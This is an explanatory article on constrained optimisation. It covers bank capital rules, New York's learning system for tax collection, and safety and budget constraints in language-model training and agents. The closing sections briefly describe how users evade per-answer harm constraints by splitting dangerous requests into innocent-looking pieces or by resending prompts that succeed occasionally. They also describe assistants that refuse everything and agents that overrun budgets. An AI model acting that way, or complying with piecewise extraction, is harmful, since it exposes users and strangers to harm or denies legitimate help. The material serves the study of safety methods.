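The change is still incomplete ten years after the committee adopted it. Canada and Japan have put the framework into force, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The European Union will start on 1 January 2027, after two postponements. Britain plans to start in 2027 with the standardised approach, which uses formulas set by regulators. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that draft British regulations would delay the new rules for internal models until 1 January 2028 and let banks keep their existing models in the meantime.

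In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals* (March 2026) describes a plan to replace value at risk with a measure based on expected shortfall, but only for banks with significant trading activity. The rules were not yet final on 1 December, when the official in charge of bank supervision said the Federal Reserve expected to finish them shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

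Even where the framework applies, banks might not use an expected-shortfall model. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that Bank of Montreal and UBS chose the standardised approach. The European Commission says few banks anywhere have adopted the new internal models.

The Commission's June 2026 regulation would also soften the European rules until the end of 2029. In August, the EU's banking authority, the EBA (2026), noted that the European Parliament and Council were still examining it. The regulation would let a bank use a multiplier to offset any rise in its capital requirement, so that European banks don't lose business to foreign ones. The capital requirement would then reflect competition as well as risk, and so would a cost constraint copied from it.

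Another provision sets the probability of default to zero for government debt in banks' default-risk models. An agent that maximised return, constrained only by that measure of default risk, would have no reason to avoid the bonds of a nearly bankrupt government. Expected shortfall would still capture some of the risk through changes in the bonds' prices.

### Tax collection in New York

New York State's tax department began using a constrained learning system in December 2009, years before most of the research on safe reinforcement learning. The system recommends what to do about each person or business that owes tax. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes how it works. The reward is the money collected, and the main cost is staff time.

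These are some of the actions, with the estimated time each takes and the maximum number per day:

| Action | Staff hours | Daily maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Send a letter | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Make a phone call | 0.14 | 2,000 |
| Issue a warrant, a legal claim on the debtor's property | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Issue a levy, which makes a bank or other third party hand over money | 0.09 | 5,000 |
| Order an income execution, which takes part of the debtor's income | 0.01 | 10 |
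| Visit in person | 0.625 | 5,000 |

Each office has its own number of staff hours per day. The call centre had 225 in the example settings, enough for about 1,600 phone calls if its staff did nothing else. One district office had 30, enough for 48 visits.

#### How the system uses the hours

The system describes each debtor with about 200 facts, such as the amount owed, recent payments and earlier warrants. It sorts debtors into groups for which each action has a similar effect, then solves:

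maximise Σ R(x, a) × M(x, a) subject to Σ C(x, a) × M(x, a) ≤ B

M is the number of debtors in group x who get action a, R is the estimated long-term gain from that action, C is the staff time it takes and B is the staff time available. "No action" counts as an action, so every debtor gets one. The real system applies the limit office by office.

Looking ahead matters because a warrant may bring in no money by itself. State law requires one before a levy, so most of a warrant's value comes from the later actions it allows. The system learns R by repeatedly adding the immediate gain to the value of the debtor's next state, assuming that future actions must also fit within the staff limits.

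Abe and colleagues deliberately departed from Altman's standard model, which limits a total over the whole course of events. They instead averaged the cost over the population of debtors at one time, because an office has a fixed number of hours at any time and can't make up for an overloaded day with a quiet one later. This approach assumes that the mix of debtors stays fairly stable. The average predicts the day's work well when there are many small tasks. If the lengths of 1,600 calls vary independently, with a standard deviation equal to their average, the total will usually be within about 11 hours of the planned 225.

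The law requires a stricter kind of limit. The department's staff wrote about 300 legal and business rules, which the system applies to each debtor separately. One forbids a levy without a completed warrant, and another forbids a letter to an address known to be invalid. Compliance in other cases can't make up for breaking such a rule, so the system removes the forbidden action.

Capacity limits can still lead to unequal treatment. In one group of 1,625 debtors, the system referred 201 cases to a district office and recommended no action for the other 1,424. The learned policy gives everyone in the group a 12% chance of referral, so debtors in the same position are treated differently only because the office could not take more cases.

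#### Results

Before relying on the system, the developers reweighted past cases to estimate its gains, as medical researchers do with patient records. They had to estimate how likely the old policy was to choose each action, because nobody had written that policy down as probabilities. Their formula reweights a single action and takes the later results from cases handled the old way. This avoids the tiny samples that come from matching a long series of decisions, but it doesn't test the new policy from start to finish.

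Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues (2012), in *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*, report what happened in use:

| Measure | Change from 2009 to 2010 |
|---|---|
| Revenue from overdue tax | Up $83 million, or 8.22% |
| Revenue from field offices | Up $32 million, or 12% |
| Number of warrants | Down 9% |
| Number of levies | Down 3% |

Warrants that followed the system's recommendations brought in 22% more revenue each than earlier ones, and levies brought in 11% more. Collections normally grew by 2% to 4% a year, so Miller and colleagues credit the system with $40 million to $50 million of the increase. The state had spent about $4 million on the project, in addition to IBM's own research.

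This comparison of one year with the next had no control group, and the economy was also recovering from a recession. Some evidence suggests that the system did help. The department had trouble replacing staff in 2010, and the year before had been unusually good because banks had started matching their customers against lists of debtors. The department had forecast growth of only 3%. Still, two annual totals can't show how much of the gain came from the system. The software could run two models side by side, and a random split between the old rules and the new policy would have given a much clearer answer.

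The evidence on capacity is easier to accept because an office can count its staff hours. The system's limits are a much poorer measure of harm to debtors. A levy takes less staff time than a phone call, and a warrant takes a fourteenth as much time as a call. Both therefore have a lower cost than a call when cost is measured in staff hours, although either can do far more damage to the debtor.

Miller and colleagues count the fall in warrants and levies as a benefit to the public, and it probably was, but the staff limits didn't require it. If levies had brought in more money per hour, the system would have recommended more of them, within the legal rules and the daily maximum of 5,000. That many levies would take 450 staff hours, twice what the call centre had.

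## Language models

A company that runs a language model wants to limit how many of its answers do harm and how much it spends producing them. Harm is a risk, while the text, tool calls and money used to produce an answer are resources. Researchers have turned both into cost constraints. Software can count resources as the model uses them, but it can't measure harm directly, so researchers usually train a second model to predict how people would judge each answer.

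### A cost model for harmful answers

Developers often finish a language model's training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people give only one overall preference, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm in each comparison. For example, a detailed reply to someone who asks how to become a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal but much more dangerous.

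Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements and put a limit on harm:

1. Crowdworkers label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories.
2. They rank answers to the same prompt by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
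4. The language model learns to raise the average reward while a Lagrange multiplier, adjusted during training, keeps the average cost within a limit.

Asking separate questions also made the crowdworkers agree with each other more often. Their agreement rate was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% on a single overall preference.

The cost model gives each answer a score, C. Its training treats the score as a prediction of the label:

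Pr(label is "harmful") = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

A score of 0 means the two labels are equally likely, while a score of 5 means a 99.3% chance of "harmful". These probabilities are rough, because the same score also has to fit the rankings. The score mostly reflects how confident the model is that an answer is harmful, rather than how much harm the answer would do. The rankings add some information about severity, but only among answers to the same prompt.

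Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they replaced it with E[C] ≤ d, where the developer chooses d. (Their formula gives d the opposite sign.) They describe d as a control on the probability of harmful answers. Lowering d should make harmful answers rarer, but a developer can't tell from d how many there will be.

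Researchers ran the procedure three times on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round on, they added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's test answers harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. Many of the test prompts were about dangerous subjects, so ordinary users would see a different rate. Seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than the adjustable weight.

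### When very safe answers offset harmful ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) object in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that a limit on average cost allows what they call safety compensation, where safe answers offset harmful ones. In their example, a model gives a safe answer with a cost of −10 and a harmful one with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which is within a limit of 0.

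This average is misleading. By the label's formula, the two answers have about a 0% and a 99% chance of being harmful, which averages to about 50%. A single answer with a score of −2.5 would have only an 8% chance.

Compensation is also a bigger problem here than for the delivery robot. A trip that passes nobody has a cost of 0, so it can offset only a limited amount of time near people on other trips. A learned score can go far below zero, so one answer scored −10 offsets two scored 5.

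The remedy in Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) is to count every negative score as zero before averaging:

penalty = λ × E[max(C, 0)]

The average in this formula is 2.5 for the two answers. Safe answers can no longer offset harmful ones, and training on safe answers aims only at helpfulness. The weight λ rises, up to a maximum, whenever a batch contains harmful answers, and it never falls.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. The cost model and GPT-4 each judged whether answers were safe:

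| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None added | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None added | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

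With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well below zero, yet the cost model still classified 23% of its answers as harmful. RePO did better on both models, and it slightly raised the helpfulness score while Safe RLHF lowered it. The cost-model column is biased in favor of both methods because they were trained against that cost model. GPT-4's judgments are more independent, though they cover mostly different prompts. The Llama comparison is fairer than the Alpaca one, because for Alpaca, Peng and colleagues used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already released.

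RePO does not keep every answer within the limit, although that aim motivates the method. According to its own cost model, 4% and 9% of answers were still harmful.

A later experiment gives another reason to distrust the average cost. When Li and colleagues applied their method for learning costs to a language model, its average cost was −3.03, almost the same as −2.97 for Safe RLHF. But judges preferred its answers to the starting model's on harmlessness 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. Averages from different studies also can't be compared. Safe RLHF averaged −2.97 in this study and −12.50 in the table above, but those numbers don't show which model was safer.

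*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends limiting the average cost, arguing that a limit on every answer would make training brittle by tying it to the worst violation. Its penalty uses max(E[C], 0), which resembles RePO's but averages the costs before clipping at zero. For the answers at −10 and 5, that penalty is zero. The objection is a good one against any guarantee about all possible answers, since nobody can search them all. It is weaker against RePO, which averages the violations in each batch rather than searching for the worst one.

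### What later methods changed

Some successors change what the limit guarantees. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on expected cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. In the simplest version of a distribution constraint, the new model may not exceed any level of cost more often than a reference model does. Very safe answers then can't offset harmful ones, but the reference model must itself be acceptable.

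Other methods simplify training. Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and a multiplier that changes throughout training. *BSO* (2026) describes how SafeDPO avoids most of these parts by editing the preference data. Wherever people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two before training the language model. The swap needs no learned score, so there is no scale to misread, but the developer also has no limit to state in advance and check afterwards.

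Another gap between theory and practice is that the usual method's guarantees cover an average over the versions of the model produced during training, while the developer releases the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with an algorithm designed to make the last version stable. The limit is still on expected cost, so even a stable model could give harmful answers to some prompts.

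*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) allows several limits at once, such as those on toxicity, deception and privacy violations, and offers guarantees during training as well. Because the limits are separate, a response cannot make up for leaking an address by being polite. As with robots, the guarantees during training matter most if the model learns from real users.

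### Limits on length and on questions

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model may write thousands of them before it answers, and the computing costs money.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small reasoning model to keep to a length stated in the prompt. They told it how many tokens to think for on each maths problem, choosing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was:

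reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested tokens − actual tokens|

At a rate of 0.0003 per token, missing the requested length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. Another version treats the requested length as a maximum. A correct answer receives 0.5 at the limit and gradually less beyond it. If the rate is the same, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens against a limit of 512 still receives about 0.2, while a wrong one receives nothing. This is a soft limit with a fixed penalty rate, not a constraint in the CMDP sense.

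At 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained models were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than models using a method that forces them to stop or continue, partly because forced stops interrupt the reasoning. The average output length was within about 3% of the requested length on maths, but off by 20% to 40% on other subjects.

The 3% figure has the same weakness as an average harm score, since answers that run long offset ones that run short. The typical error for a single maths answer was 18%, or about 190 tokens on a request for 1,024. An operator with a monthly bill can ignore these errors, but one with a fixed limit on each answer needs a cutoff too.

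A model can also use up its user's attention. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, trained a coding model to decide when to ask about unclear instructions, while limiting the average number of questions it asked per task. They counted individual questions instead of messages, so the model couldn't get around the limit by putting five questions in one message.

Before training, the model asked 0.86 questions per task, and its programs passed 69% of the tests on average. After two training runs with a limit of 0.75, it asked 0.72 and 0.78 questions per task, and its programs passed about 75% and 76% of the tests. The second run slightly exceeded the limit, which applied only during training. Limits of 0 and 0.25 made results worse than before training. Raising the limit above 1 brought no further gain, and the multiplier stayed near zero. Rajput and Vogelstein acknowledge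 that some of the improvement came from better coding.

An average suits this resource. Clear tasks need no questions and muddled ones may need several, and the trained models did tend to ask more about the harder tasks. A user who brings only muddled tasks will face more questions than the limit suggests, but presumably benefits from them. (Another language model played the user in this study, so nobody measured real annoyance.)

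### Agents with a budget

A language model agent takes many steps, each of which may use more tokens, searches or paid tools. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured how a strict token cap affects such an agent. A compressed open model with 30 billion parameters tried to repair 136 faulty functions, four times under each set of conditions. The cap of 1,532 tokens was enough for roughly two attempts.

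| Conditions | Solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Cap, agent not told | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, agent told | 57.9% | 1,053 |
| Cap, agent given an unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 992 |

Adding any sentence seems to help the agent about as much as telling it its budget. The researchers found this by using an unrelated sentence as a control, without which they might have concluded that the budget information itself helps.

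The cap has a larger downside than the last column suggests. Runs without a cap used about 9,460 more tokens each and solved 20 percentage points more tasks, so each additional solved task took about 47,000 tokens. An operator should weigh those tokens against the value of a repaired function. A looser cap might recover many of those tasks with fewer extra tokens.

Training can teach a language model to adapt to a budget when an instruction in the prompt doesn't. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to complete requests in simulated apps. They trained a separate model for each type of budget, which limited steps, tokens or calls to the apps and varied from task to task. The agent received its total and remaining budget at every turn, as in the budget-tracking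 methods for robots.

Even with this information, the larger untrained model finished only 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one finished 19%. Training with most of the rewards that penalised going over budget improved on this, though no reward produced an agent that always kept to its budget. The trained agents learned to combine calls when the step budget was tight, making about 1.9 calls per step with 10 steps available and 1.5 or 1.6 with 32.

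These are three of the rewards they compared, with the average gap to the best method at each budget:

| What happens when a training run exceeds its budget | Gap in tasks solved within budget |
|---|---|
| It continues but earns nothing | 3.33 points |
| It continues but earns −1 | 6.00 points |
| It stops immediately | 7.56 points |

The reward of −1 generally produced the best compliance, perhaps because the agent became too hesitant near the limit to finish some tasks. Letting runs continue past the budget gave better results than stopping them, since the agent could learn from exceeding it. Overruns are harmless in training, and this result is not evidence against a hard stop in deployment.

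Lamb and colleagues also avoid a resource version of safety compensation. If one limit covers all budgets together, an agent can break the tight ones and make up for it on the generous ones. The part of their work that uses constraints therefore gives each budget its own limit on how often the agent may exceed it.

A model can also stay within its budget and still spend it poorly. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) charges 18 units for a local search, 260 for deep research and 520 for calling a person. On 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, Anthropic's Sonnet exceeded the budget 74% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, by contrast, never used deep research on the 115 questions that required it, and in a separate test with budgets large enough to cover escalation, it escalated only 3% of the time. Stronger models released since then may choose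 better.

Agents also forecast their resource use poorly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted five models partway through tasks to estimate how much more they would need, and all five underestimated more often than they overestimated. The forecasts were still useful, because stopping whenever a model labelled its task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs while reducing the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

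### What software can enforce while the model runs

A program can count tokens as a model produces them and stop the model at the limit, whether or not it has learned to use fewer. The program can do the same with tool calls, and with money if it has the prices. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that are given the exact price of every tool before they call it, although what the tool will return is uncertain.

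Many systems still lack a check on spending. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents that overspent between 2023 and 2026. A loop that retries a failed action at a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan took the cases from public complaints, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

Khan's remedy sets aside the estimated cost of each call beforehand and refuses any call that the remaining money can't cover. In 160 live tests at varying settings, spending never exceeded the cap. The details matter, though:

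- The estimate has to be high enough to be safe. Khan's default sets aside four to six times the actual cost, so the program may refuse calls that the budget could have covered.
- Some reasoning models write hidden tokens that the provider bills for but that the usual cap on output doesn't cover. The operator then needs a limit that the provider enforces.
- Several agents can each read the same balance and spend it at once. In one test this broke the cap in all 30 runs, while a counter that made the agents take turns never did.

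The designer must also count what the provider charges for. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), a successful tool call uses one unit of the budget and a failed call uses none. If the provider bills for failed calls, this rule would not count the retry loops Khan describes. The method's separate limit on output tokens would eventually stop such a loop, but only after the fees had accumulated.

Software can also run a cost model on each finished answer and block any that scores above zero. This strictly limits the score, but it limits harm only as well as the score measures it. The combined cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation classified 85.83% of test answers correctly. A filter that caught harmful answers at that rate would miss about one in seven of them. Some harm also can't be detected from the text, because it depends on what the reader does next.

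### Episodes, and who bears the cost

An episode was clearly one trip for the delivery robot, but for a language model it might be one answer, one conversation, one task or one month on a customer's account. The right choice depends on what the cost measures.

| Quantity | Episode | Who bears it | What the limit should apply to | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | One conversation | The user or a stranger | Every answer for severe harm, a rate for minor harm | Risk |
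| Output tokens | One answer | Whoever pays for computing | Every total | Resource |
| Tool calls | One task | The company running the agent | Every total | Resource |
| Money | One billing period | The account holder | Every total | Resource |
| Questions to the user | One task | The user | The average, with a cap per task | Resource |

Safe RLHF treats each answer as a separate episode, so a user can get around its constraint by asking for dangerous instructions in five innocent-looking pieces. Adding up the cost scores over a conversation would be worse, because scores can be negative, and twenty friendly replies at −5 would offset a harmful one at 99. A better rule uses the highest score of any answer and also applies the cost model to the conversation as a whole.

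Harm also differs from the other rows in who bears the cost. A company that overspends on tokens pays for them itself, and a patient who risks a side effect hopes to benefit from the drug. But someone whose address an assistant reveals to a stalker gets nothing from the conversation.

### What developers have reported

Some developers have described training models with limits on length. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a reasoning model from the South Korean company Naver with both of L1's rewards and five limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Lamb and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, trained a separate version for each level of effort, with a penalty that applies in full as soon as a run exceeds its limit, then combined the versions. Lamb and colleagues also cite a DeepSeek model trained with a penalty that grows with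 every token. All of these methods penalize length in the reward, and none limits average cost with an adjustable multiplier.

On harm, Dai and colleagues cite reports in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe using adversarial prompts during RLHF, and they cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of combining separate objectives using hand-set weights. Neither practice is a cost constraint. These accounts date from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show what the companies do now.

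### Does a budget for harm make sense?

Suppose an assistant holds 100 million conversations a day, and its developer accepts one seriously harmful answer per million conversations, or 100 a day. It would be absurd to treat the 100 as a budget, so that an assistant that had given 60 harmful answers by the evening could give 40 more. Yet training under such a limit gives the assistant the same incentive as the delivery robot to use its whole allowance, unless the developer also penalises harm below the limit.

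The same number is more useful as a ceiling in testing. By the rule of three, the developer would need about three million test conversations without a seriously harmful answer, and those conversations would have to resemble real ones. Realistic tests are harder to arrange here than for the robot, because pedestrians usually try to avoid being hit, while some users look for prompts that produce harmful answers and repeat the ones that work. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A low average rate of harmful answers to ordinary prompts offers no protection against that user, so the developer needs to test the prompts that attackers use separately.

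An assistant that refuses everything would pass all these tests, so the developer also needs to limit wrongful refusals. A limit on their average rate works reasonably well, since a user can usually rephrase the request. An average limit is also acceptable for rude wording. For instructions that could help someone kill many people, the developer should block every answer that a filter flags, even though this will sometimes block harmless answers, such as one to a chemistry student.
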